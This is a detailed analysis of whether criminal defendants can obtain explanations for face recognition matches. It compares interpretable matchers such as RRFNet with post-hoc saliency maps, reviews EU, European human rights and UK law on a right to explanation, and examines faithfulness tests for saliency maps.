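Garrett and Rudin call a model interpretable, or a "glass box", if people can see which factors it used in a particular case and how it combined them. One of their examples is a checklist used in New Mexico to predict whether a defendant will commit a new crime. It gives 2 points for being under 23, 3 for a pending charge and so on, up to 13. A defendant who sees the sheet can point out that the pending charge belongs to someone else, which would be impossible if the defendant saw only the score.

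Publishing a black-box network doesn't make its weights any easier to interpret. Conversely, a company could show a defendant the reasoning behind one result and keep the rest of the model secret. That might suit vendors who worry about trade secrets, although the defense then couldn't test the model's accuracy. Some of Garrett and Rudin's evidence concerns secrecy rather than interpretability. New York City stopped using its DNA software after a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code and experts found serious flaws. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that the city had kept the program secret but that nobody had designed it to be unreadable.

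People who hold this view object to post-hoc explanations for several reasons. An explanation can be wrong about the model, and different methods often disagree, with no way to tell which is right. Explanations also tend to fail on close decisions, where a defendant most needs them. Even an accurate map of the important pixels doesn't show how the model combined them. Their most serious objection is that a bad explanation can make a black box look more trustworthy.

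Garrett's (2025) slides for defense lawyers, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*, illustrate the problem with two heat maps for a photo of a husky. One is supposed to explain why a network would call the picture a husky, and the other why it would call it a flute, but the maps look almost the same. This is a good warning, though it involves a classifier, not a face matcher.

Garrett and Rudin base the right on existing constitutional guarantees. A defendant can't effectively cross-examine an expert who doesn't know what the software relied on. They also share the objection that an error rate is only an average. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Garrett says that a black box "offers no notice", meaning notice of the factors behind a decision, not just notice that police ran a search.

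Some people who work in the justice system share this instinct. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* reports three participants' answers to interview questions about opaque algorithms. One would exclude evidence from such algorithms, because "the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". The other two had concerns but would not exclude it entirely.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

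Garrett and Rudin think judges tolerate black boxes largely because they assume a readable model would be less accurate. For data that fits in a spreadsheet, there is good evidence against that assumption. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, can use up to 137 inputs. Researchers matched its accuracy with a rule that predicts rearrest within two years if a person

- has more than three prior crimes,
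- is 18 to 20 and male, or
- is 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes.

One theory about why this works is that whether someone commits another crime depends partly on chance, so many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Faces are a harder case. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says the supposed trade-off is often false "particularly when the data are structured", meaning organized into meaningful features such as age, and pixels have no such meaning. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, she accepts that computer vision benefits from very complex models, but argues that developers can design a complex network to show its reasoning.

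The main evidence is ProtoPNet, a 2019 network that identifies birds. It compares parts of a photo with parts of training photos of each species, scores each comparison and adds up the scores. A birdwatcher can see, for example, that it classified a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because of the red cap. Garrett and Rudin report that it was as accurate as comparable black-box models.

But ProtoPNet can only choose among species it was trained on, whereas a police matcher has to compare people it was not trained on. Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues told the US Justice Department's research agency in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* that "nothing will be lost in performance" by requiring transparency, a claim that goes well beyond what the bird study could show about faces.

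### A matcher that adds up patches

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, October 2025) provides better evidence. It describes a matcher called RRFNet. Kevin Bowyer, a co-author, also worked on the Notre Dame lineup experiment. A receptive field is the part of a picture that can affect a given number inside a network. In an ordinary matcher, it can cover the whole face. RRFNet cuts the face into small, overlapping square patches, computes a separate embedding for each, and averages them to get the embedding of the whole face.

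Suppose the probe's patches have embeddings f₁ to f_K, with average F, and the gallery photo's patches have embeddings g₁ to g_K, with average G. The cosine similarity of the two faces is then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ · gⱼ) / (K² |F| |G|).

Each term in the sum compares one patch of the probe with one patch of the gallery photo. If the patches are 28 pixels wide on a picture 112 pixels wide, each face has 33 of them, and the score is the sum of 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms. Nobody has to estimate how much each pair of patches contributed to the score, because its term is that contribution. The terms also stay the same if a developer rotates every embedding, unlike gradient maps that depend on individual positions in the embedding.

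An invented example with only two patches per face shows what a lawyer would receive:

| | Gallery photo: eyes | Gallery photo: mouth |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe: eyes** | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| **Probe: mouth** | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The terms add up to a score of 0.50, and 76 percent of that comes from comparing the eyes in one image with the eyes in the other. If both people wear glasses, the lawyer can ask whether the glasses affected the score. But the lawyer can't say that the score would have been 0.09 without the eyes, because removing those patches would also change the averages F and G. An expert would have to run the comparison again.

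Earlier designs came close to this. The xCos model reports a score for each patch, but those scores can depend on pixels from all over the face. BagNet does restrict the receptive field, but its better version averaged 92.75 percent accuracy in Ozturk and colleagues' tests, compared with 95.09 percent for ArcFace, the standard matcher.

RRFNet does much better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each matcher correctly judged to be the same person or different people. The matchers used networks of similar design and were trained on the same four million photos.

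| Test set | Main difficulty | ArcFace, whole face | RRFNet, 56-pixel patches | RRFNet, 28-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Everyday photos | 99.82 | 99.75 | 99.77 |
| CFP-FP | Front view against profile | 99.27 | 99.37 | 99.30 |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 94.50 | 94.98 | 94.57 |
| AgeDB | Different ages | 98.02 | 98.03 | 98.02 |
| CALFW | Different ages | 95.98 | 95.97 | 96.02 |
| Eclipse | Different lighting | 84.35 | 84.28 | 83.37 |
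| Hadrian | Different facial hair | 93.70 | 95.80 | 94.47 |
| Average | | 95.09 | 95.46 | 95.07 |

The larger patches score slightly higher than the whole face on average, mostly because of the facial hair test. The smaller patches, which give a more detailed breakdown, score about the same as the whole face overall but about a point lower when the lighting differs. Hiding some patches during training raised the average for the larger patches to as much as 95.69.

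The researchers also tried a simpler design that compares each patch only with the patch in the same place on the other face. With 28-pixel patches, it scored just 90.32 percent on CPLFW, where the poses differ. RRFNet compares every patch with every other, and the best match for a patch is often in a different place. For photos of the same person, the most similar patch was in the same place 49.6 percent of the time on Hadrian but only 20.3 percent on CFP-FP.

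This is partly desirable, since turning the head moves the nose to another part of the picture. Neighboring patches also share half their pixels, so some of these matches may be off by only one step. But a heat map of one photo doesn't show which part of the other photo each patch matched. A lawyer should ask for the list of pairs, in case a patch of cheek matched a patch of forehead.

The breakdown takes little time to produce. On an ordinary processor, RRFNet with 28-pixel patches took 0.29 seconds per pair, compared with 0.11 seconds for ArcFace alone and 61 seconds for ArcFace plus a map from xFace, the slow masking method. RRFNet took longer to train, at 81 hours compared with 17 for ArcFace. Searching a large gallery needn't take longer, because the system can store one average embedding per face and compute the 1,089 terms only for the candidates it returns.

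### Names for the parts of a face

A square of pixels is still awkward to discuss in court. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) base their explanation on features that people already have words for. They use points on the face, located by Google's MediaPipe software, to divide the picture into 13 regions, including the background. Their method resembles the masking methods, but it removes a whole region, such as the nose, from both photos at once. It also removes regions one after another, because some may matter only in combination. It produces a chart of facial regions as well as a map.

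Larger regions tend to affect the score more, so the researchers adjust the chart's values for each region's area in both photos. If two regions change the score equally but one is twice as large in each photo, the larger one gets a quarter of the weight. An expert should therefore also report the unadjusted change in score.

The division also leaves out the ears and hair, both of which facial examiners compare. One reason is that earlier work found that ears matter less to matchers than eyes do. Although the chart uses familiar words, it is still a post-hoc explanation of a black box. Doh and colleagues warn that human categories can bias an explanation, since a matcher may not divide up a face as people do. For now, a defendant could get an exact breakdown in squares or an approximate one in words.

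### What a juror could do with the breakdown

A juror has to decide whether two photos show the same person, and knowing which patches matched may not help much. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* similarly argues that seeing how a medical algorithm reached a recommendation doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. Jurors would still need to know how often faces with patches this similar belong to different people.

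Ozturk and colleagues' results support this objection. The nose and eyes usually contributed most to the score, and blurring them sharply lowered the scores of pairs of different people, with a similar effect on pairs of the same person. A breakdown that credits the nose and eyes could therefore accompany a true match or a false one. RRFNet is also opaque within each patch, where a network of up to 100 layers produces the embedding. It can show that two left eyes contributed a lot to the score, but not what made them similar.

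The probe image may be too poor for the breakdown to mean much. The face in the Shinola still was about 43 pixels wide. If it were enlarged to 112 pixels, each RRFNet patch would cover only about 11 by 11 of the original pixels, so even an exact breakdown of how the patches matched would mostly describe blur.

Still, a breakdown could expose an obvious mistake, such as a match based on two similar caps. The State couldn't dismiss the breakdown as one expert's guess about the software, which is an advantage over a post-hoc map.

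*From understanding to justifying* defends opaque networks, arguing that laboratories can validate them and that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for calculating likelihood ratios. For faces, RRFNet weakens the second argument, since a laboratory could calibrate its scores like any other matcher's. Garrett (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process*, would also keep validation, and asks judges to consider both interpretability and reliability.

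### False matches and the systems police buy

The accuracy figures are encouraging, but they come from one-to-one comparisons on fairly small test sets. On LFW's standard test of 6,000 pairs, the gap between ArcFace and RRFNet is three or four pairs. A test of that size would almost certainly miss a doubling of a very low false match rate, but that doubling would also double the expected number of false matches in a police search. RRFNet could also make fewer false matches than ArcFace. Finding out would require testing it on large galleries and poor-quality probe images, with a strict threshold.

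Police also buy finished products from companies such as NEC, Rank One and Clearview AI. Garrett and Rudin describe the face recognition systems in use as mostly black boxes. A defense expert could run RRFNet on the probe and the defendant's photo, but the breakdown would explain RRFNet's score, not the score that led police to the defendant. A low RRFNet score would still be useful as a second opinion.

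Garrett and Rudin want legislation to require interpretable, or "glass box", face recognition. They knew of no American law or proposal in 2024 that did so, and they approve of cities that have stopped using the technology in the meantime. But they would let the government use a black box if it met a high burden of showing why an interpretable model wouldn't suffice, and would then accept "explainable rather than fully interpretable outputs". If a vendor could prove that its opaque matcher makes far fewer false matches than models like RRFNet, a defendant might end up with a saliency map even under their rule.

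## Whether any law requires reasons for an individual match

American law mostly helps a defendant test a face match, through means such as the search records in *Miles* and proof of reliability under Rule 702. It rarely requires anyone to explain why the software scored two particular faces as alike. European law looks more likely to require this, because several of its texts use the word "explanation".

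If French police ran the same search, chose the same ninth face and arrested Robert Williams, no European law would clearly entitle him to the reasons for the score. The closest sources for such a right are the wording of the EU's AI Act and the reasoning in a 2022 judgment about airline passengers. Most of the other legal duties require testing, records or a human check.

### A right to an explanation, with conditions

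The AI Act is a 2024 law whose strictest rules for permitted systems cover those it classes as "high-risk". It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer, which here would be the police. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if

- the deployer took a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output,
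- the decision has legal effects on the person, or affects them about as seriously, and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

An arrest would easily meet the last two conditions. The police would then owe Williams "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

His search would very likely count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. They also cover searches that start with a picture from the internet, like the one in *Miles*. But if police photograph someone in custody and search with that mugshot, the draft treats the person as actively involved, so the search is not high-risk under this heading. *European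 Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) dates the draft to May 19. No final version had appeared by early December.

The Act exempts a system that only performs a "preparatory" task, so a vendor might argue, as the New Jersey prosecutors did, that its software only produces a lead. The vendor makes that assessment itself, although regulators can overrule and fine it. The argument is hard to make under the draft, which does not treat a system that produces a specific recommendation as preparatory. The Commission expects searches that return ranked candidates to meet the high-risk requirements even though police must corroborate the result.

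The first condition in Article 86, that the decision be "taken by the deployer", is a bigger problem because outside offices ran the searches that matched Williams, Tolbert and Arteaga. If one force runs the search and another makes the arrest, Article 86, read literally, might not entitle the arrested person to an explanation.

A court could close that gap. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused loans based on scores calculated by a German credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, partly because people would otherwise lose legal protection when one company calculated the score and another acted on it. The case concerned data protection law, but the same reasoning would suit a police force that relies on another force's match.

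Article 86 is also subject to exceptions and restrictions in other EU or national law, so a country could limit explanations that might harm an investigation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, reads this as a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since the GDPR does not cover police work on crimes, Article 86 could matter more to an arrested suspect than to someone refused a loan.

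To understand the "role" of the system in his arrest, Williams would need to know how the search and the examiner produced his name, and what other evidence police had. A saliency map would not provide this information, which could fit in a one-page letter.

The map is more likely to be required as part of the "main elements of the decision". The decision is the arrest, not the match score, so if a fingerprint also tied Williams to the shop, the reasons for the score would be a minor part of it. If the match was nearly all the police had, as Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in Kentucky, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the reasons for it are a main element. A recital (a nonbinding passage in the Act's introduction) supports this argument because it calls for explanations that give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026),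 from the European consumer organization BEUC, also calls for explanations that let people "effectively challenge" decisions, though its examples come from areas such as credit and insurance. A heat map that only highlights the nose and eyes would not meet that standard.

### Duties that vendors and police owe to others

Three other parts of the AI Act also bear on explanation, but none of them gives the suspect a right to demand it.

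| Provision | Who owes what | Treatment of police |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The vendor owes deployers a system whose output they can interpret, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | No general exception |
| Article 14 | The vendor must design for human oversight, and two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it | EU or national law can drop the two-person check if it considers the check disproportionate |
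| Article 26 | Police need permission from a judge or a similar authority for a targeted search of recorded footage, and must document each use in the police file | The first identification of a suspect needs no permission, and regulators who ask for the file do not get sensitive operational data |

A saliency map fits best under Article 13, which requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any features of the system that help explain its output. A vendor that supplied accurate maps with each candidate could reasonably claim that the maps helped police interpret the results. But "where applicable" suggests that a vendor without such a feature need not add one. Any map would also go to the examiner, and Williams would see it only if some other law gave him access.

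Article 14 is similar. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the tools available, and a map could be one of those tools. A map can't replace either of the two people who confirm the match. The four-minute review in the real case would be hard to defend as separate verification. Giving both reviewers the same map could make their checks less separate, since it would draw their attention to the same parts of the face.

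The Commission reads the permission requirement in Article 26 narrowly. Its draft guidelines apply the requirement to targeted searches, which trace where a particular suspect was or went, but not to initial identifications, which seek to identify the person in a picture. Police therefore need no permission to compare a face from shop video with a database for the first time. They would need it to search station cameras for Williams afterward, and would have to request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refused, they would have to stop the search and delete the results. Deletion protects privacy, but it could also destroy a result that placed the suspect somewhere else.

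Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of any kind of search they run on recorded footage. The Commission's explanation of initial identification gives "score 8/10 that this is Person A" as an example of such an output. Police could easily read this as an 80 percent chance that the match is correct, the mistake King warned about in the Williams case.

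For a defense lawyer, the most useful part of the Act may be Article 12, which requires these systems to be able to log when each search took place, which database it used, which input led to a match and who verified the result. A police force that kept such logs could not easily answer that it had "no file", as happened in *Miles*. But the minimum storage period is only six months, and police arrested Williams about ten months after the search.

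### Why most of this is still years away

Nearly all of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 to December 2, 2027, for systems like police face search, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86.

Older systems have longer to comply. If a vendor put a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, the vendor and the authority must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. One sale before the new date gives later copies of the same model the same extra time, so a police force could buy an unchanged product in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.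 Vendors often retrain their matchers, and it is unclear whether a newly trained network counts as a significant change. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives an even later date, December 31, 2030, for AI components of certain large EU databases.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the delay, gave it as August 2, 2026. The July amendments did not postpone Article 86 itself, and the consolidated dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still give August 2 as the general start date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to police face search until December 2027.

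A suspect's lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Police could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet, and that older systems have until 2030 to comply anyway.

No court has ruled on the point. The police reading seems stronger for older systems, because the transition rule suspends the whole Act for them, not just the postponed articles.

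### Data protection law for police

The 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police in the EU handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorize such decisions only if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive mentions an explanation of the decision in a recital, but not in the binding article.

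Police would answer that nothing in Williams's case was solely automated, because an examiner chose his photo. The defense could reply by citing *SCHUFA*, where people were also involved and the Court looked at how heavily they relied on the score. That reply is stronger against an officer who accepts the top result without looking than against an examiner who worked through a long list and picked the ninth face.

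A saliency map would not satisfy Article 11, which calls for a person with the power to change the decision. The directive's right of access lets people ask what data police hold about them, subject to restrictions that protect investigations, but it does not include the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

### What the Court of Justice means by an explanation

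The Court interpreted that GDPR right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

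Masking methods can produce something close to what the Court's test requires. In the worked example with the black glasses, an expert could report that covering the glasses lowered the score below the threshold. A defendant can understand this and respond to it. The heat map alone would probably not meet the test, because it doesn't show how much the score changed.

The judgment also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Under New Jersey's *Pickett* test, a judge likewise weighs secrecy against disclosure, but the defendant must first show a particularized need.

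The judgment does not bind police who search for a suspect, because the GDPR does not cover that work. It could help a shopper whom a store's face recognition system bans automatically. For a suspect, it is only a guide to what "clear and meaningful" might mean in Article 86 of the AI Act.

Case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), is closer to policing. In it, the Court interpreted the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which authorities screen airline passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court barred self-learning systems that change their own screening criteria without human review. It also warned that opaque AI can make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, which may deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that remedy.

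The Court required more when a person challenges a decision before a judge. Both the judge and the person must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the screening criteria and how the program works, except where state security is at stake.

The warning about opacity doesn't depend on the type of data or on whether a system keeps learning after training. It is therefore still relevant to face matchers, although vendors would be right to point out that the case involved booking data and that the ban on self-learning systems does not cover a matcher whose weights stay fixed after training, as they normally do. Article 47 also applies whenever national authorities act under EU law, which includes police processing face data under the Law Enforcement Directive.

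If a court extended the reasoning to faces, a saliency map might not be enough, because it doesn't show how the matcher combined the highlighted regions. RRFNet's patch-by-patch breakdown would come closer to meeting the requirement. A court might also decide that records, error rates and a careful human comparison provide an effective remedy without an explanation of the score. In the passenger judgment, the court relied heavily on human review of every automated hit.

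### Human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered police use of face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro days later. The court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression, and called for detailed rules and strong safeguards.

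Glukhin could not prove that police had used the software, since Russian law did not require them to record a search or tell him about it. The court accepted that they had used it, partly for that reason. The case supports the view that the defense needs records. It offers little support for saliency maps, because the match was correct and the court did not decide whether a suspect is owed reasons for a match.

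A fair-trial case from the same year may be more useful to a defendant. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organization, largely because data showed that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair, partly because he had no real opportunity to challenge that data. The national courts had neither given him the raw data nor properly explained why not. A defendant could use the case to demand the probe, the candidate list and an independent test of the matcher. To demand a saliency map, the defendant would also have to argue that testing is impossible without one.

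### Britain after *Bridges*

British courts have so far considered whether police may use face recognition and how carefully they must check it. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's scanning of crowds in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled for him, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

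The force had also never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release the details needed to test this, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force from its own legal duty to consider equality. To meet that duty, the force needs error rates by group, which a saliency map of a single match can't provide.

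A second major challenge failed in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes how London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after live face recognition matched him to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion. The court found that the policy set clear limits on who could be on a watchlist and where cameras could operate.

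The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The case did not address the reasons for an individual match. An explanation might not have helped Thompson much, since a saliency map of a match between brothers could simply highlight a real resemblance. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

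Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. People can now get information about, and contest, significant police decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Police can set these safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision. The rules will usually not cover a face search that an examiner reviews.

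The government has also considered a dedicated law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran until February 12, 2026, with a response due within 12 weeks. Such a law could state whether a suspect is entitled to reasons, records or both, a question that neither *Bridges* nor Thompson's case decided.

### The case that would settle it

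The clearest test in the EU would be a case in which police arrest someone after December 2, 2027, mainly because of a match from a newly designed system. The person might ask for an explanation under Article 86, and the police might reply that software produced a lead and a trained examiner confirmed it. A national court could then ask the Court of Justice whether, given the right to an effective remedy, the "main elements of the decision" include why the software returned this person.

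If the Court said no, the suspect would have to rely on records, testing and the examiner's reasons. If it said yes, it would still have to decide whether a saliency map computed after the match is enough, or whether police must use a matcher that shows how it reached each match. Such references usually take more than a year, so an answer is unlikely before 2029.

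## Whether the maps show what the matcher used

A court that accepts a saliency map as an explanation assumes that the map shows what the matcher used. Researchers call this property faithfulness. A faithful map highlights the parts of the photo that affected the score, even if a human examiner would have picked others. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no known correct map to compare against. Making one would require already knowing which pixels mattered to the network, which is what the saliency map is supposed to show.

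Researchers have therefore invented indirect tests, and face maps do fairly well on some of them. But nearly all the tests use open research matchers and good photos, and most use correct matches. A defendant needs to know whether a map can explain a false match by a commercial product on a bad photo.

### Removing what the map highlights

The most common test is deletion. Software ranks the pixels in a photo by the importance the map gives them, removes the top-ranked ones a few percent at a time, and records the matcher's score after each step. If the map is right, the score should drop sharply early on. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise early. Researchers plot the scores from each test and measure the area under the curve, which for a good map is small for deletion and large for insertion.

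In the earlier example of the thief in black glasses, the glasses added 0.30 to the score, the nose 0.10 and the forehead 0.05, while the mouth took away 0.05. Suppose one map ranks the regions in that order and another ranks them in reverse.

| Regions removed | Score, correct ranking | Score, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.40 |
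| All four | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.16** | **0.44** |

A low deletion score shows that the highlighted pixels matter more to the match score than the others, at least when software removes them in this way. It doesn't show how the matcher combined them. It also can't rule out that the matcher is reacting to the holes, since a face with pieces missing looks unlike its training photos. Masking methods may also have an advantage on this test, because they make their maps by covering parts of the face, as the test does.

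When Lu and colleagues introduced CorrRISE, they adapted both tests to faces and tracked the share of matching pairs that the matcher still recognized. On LFW, the standard set of everyday photos, CorrRISE scored 23.3 percent on deletion and 85.7 percent on insertion. MinPlus, another masking method, came second of the seven methods they compared, with 30.0 and 85.2 percent. A version of Grad-CAM adapted to faces came last, with 50.7 and 65.0 percent. CorrRISE also did best on faces in varied poses and on partly covered faces.

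These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a meaningless map. Ozturk and colleagues tested such a map by ranking pixels at random, but they measured the similarity scores of matching pairs instead of the share recognized, so their numbers aren't comparable with those from the CorrRISE tests.

| Map | LFW, deletion | LFW, insertion | CFP-FP, deletion | CFP-FP, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
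| Random ranking | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| xSSAB (gradients) | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.588 |
| xFace (masking) | 0.282 | 0.787 | 0.262 | 0.805 |
| RRFNet's own breakdown, 28-pixel patches | 0.199 | 0.822 | 0.166 | 0.852 |

The xFace maps clearly beat chance on average. The xSSAB maps beat it on deletion but not on insertion, which is a poor result for a method that might be used at a border gate. RRFNet's breakdown does best, but it explains a different network from the methods in the other three rows, which could account for some of its lead.

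For some individual pairs, however, the xFace scores fell to the level of the random map. You can't tell from a good average whether the one map in a defendant's case is among these failures.

A random ranking is also easy to beat. Matchers rely on the eyes and nose for almost everyone, so a fixed map highlighting those features might score well on any pair of faces without showing anything specific to that pair. None of these comparisons includes such a map.

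### Surveillance images

Zhang and Günther tested five methods on SCface, a collection of faces that indoor security cameras recorded at several distances. Theirs is the only comparison here that used surveillance cameras. The table shows the matcher's average accuracy, in percent, as pixels are removed or restored, for the deepest of three networks.

| Method | Close, deletion | Close, insertion | Far, deletion | Far, insertion |
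|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.3 | 75.4 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| Grad-CAM, element-wise | 60.6 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| CorrRISE | 58.6 | 86.8 | 51.4 | 58.8 |
| FGGB | 59.6 | 83.2 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| FAME | 58.1 | 88.2 | 52.7 | 60.2 |

The floor seems to be a score of about 50, which the matcher would get if it rejected every pair and half the pairs were matches. At close range, FAME's insertion score is 30 points above its deletion score. At long range the gap is 7 points, and for ordinary Grad-CAM there is no gap.

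The test gives very little support to a map of a face like the one in the Shinola still, though it doesn't prove that the maps of distant faces were wrong. The matcher probably made more mistakes on those images to begin with, which left less accuracy to lose or regain. Clear, uncovered faces from another collection also scored between 50 and about 54, so factors other than distance can flatten the results.

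The element-wise version of Grad-CAM scores within three points of FAME on every figure in the table. But it makes the same assumption as Grad-CAM about which part of the photo each grid cell reflects, and Zhang and Günther's own experiments contradicted that assumption. If a method with a faulty assumption can score almost as well as the highest-scoring method, small differences in these scores are weak evidence of faithfulness.

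### Faces altered in a known place

In a better test, the researchers create the difference between two faces themselves, so they know where it is. Williford and colleagues called theirs the inpainting game. They took 561 photos of 95 people and had software repaint one region at a time, such as the nose, the mouth or the eyebrows. Each repainted photo shows an invented lookalike who differs from the real person only in that region.

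The map-making method receives a probe, another photo of the same person and a photo of the lookalike. It should highlight the repainted region, because the two candidates differ only there. To score the map, software replaces the probe's highlighted pixels with pixels from a repainted version of the probe that the method never received. The map succeeds if this makes the matcher switch to the lookalike before the map has highlighted too much of the unaltered face.

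| Matcher | DISE, 1% wrongly colored | Subtree EBP, 1% | DISE, 5% | Subtree EBP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 43.8% | 27.4% | 81.6% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.3% | 28.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| LightCNN | 20.2% | 25.0% | 58.7% | 64.3% |

DISE is the paper's masking method, and Subtree EBP traces influential units back through the network. Under the strict limit, even the better method failed more than half the time on every matcher. On ResNet-101, DISE did much better for the nose (69 percent), eyes (63 percent) and eyebrows (72 percent) than it did overall, so it must have done badly on some other regions.

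A high score in this game shows that a method can find one small, decisive difference, but real lookalikes differ slightly all over the face. The game also covers only comparisons that the matcher got right, because Williford and colleagues had to discard every case in which it couldn't tell the person from the lookalike. That left 543 of 3,648 cases for ResNet-101.

The pasted-patch test by Huber and colleagues is closer to a defendant's situation because it produces false matches. They chose LFW because good matchers make almost no mistakes on it, so nearly every error in the altered set comes from the patches. Software then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map, 5 percent at a time, and counts the remaining errors. If the map finds the patches, the errors disappear quickly. The maps beat random guessing, but the patches can cover up to 55 percent of the face, and ordinary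 false matches don't come from pasted patches.

*Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023), the xFace paper, reports a gentler version of this test on three pairs of photos, too few to establish an error rate. Knoche and Rigoll copied the eyes, half the face, or one eye and the mouth from one photo to the other. The maps marked the copied areas as similar every time, but least clearly for the eye and mouth.

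### Maps that ignore the network

Doubts about saliency maps are older than most of the saliency methods made for face recognition. In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the trained weights were left. If a map explains what the network learned, this should change the map completely.

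Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Some of the resulting maps still highlighted the object plausibly.

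Failing this check is almost enough to reject a map, because a map that doesn't depend on the matcher's weights can't show what the matcher learned. Passing proves much less, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the matcher used.

Lu and colleagues ran the random-weights check on CorrRISE, and the maps they published for the random network look like nonsense. The check was worth running because a method could produce convincing face maps just by coloring the middle of every photo. But they judged the result by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. CorrRISE also works only from the matcher's scores, so scrambling the scores was likely to change the maps anyway.

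*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends saliency maps against the 2018 result, arguing that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The 2021 experiments used pictures with several objects and networks trained to respond to only one of them. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed under these conditions.

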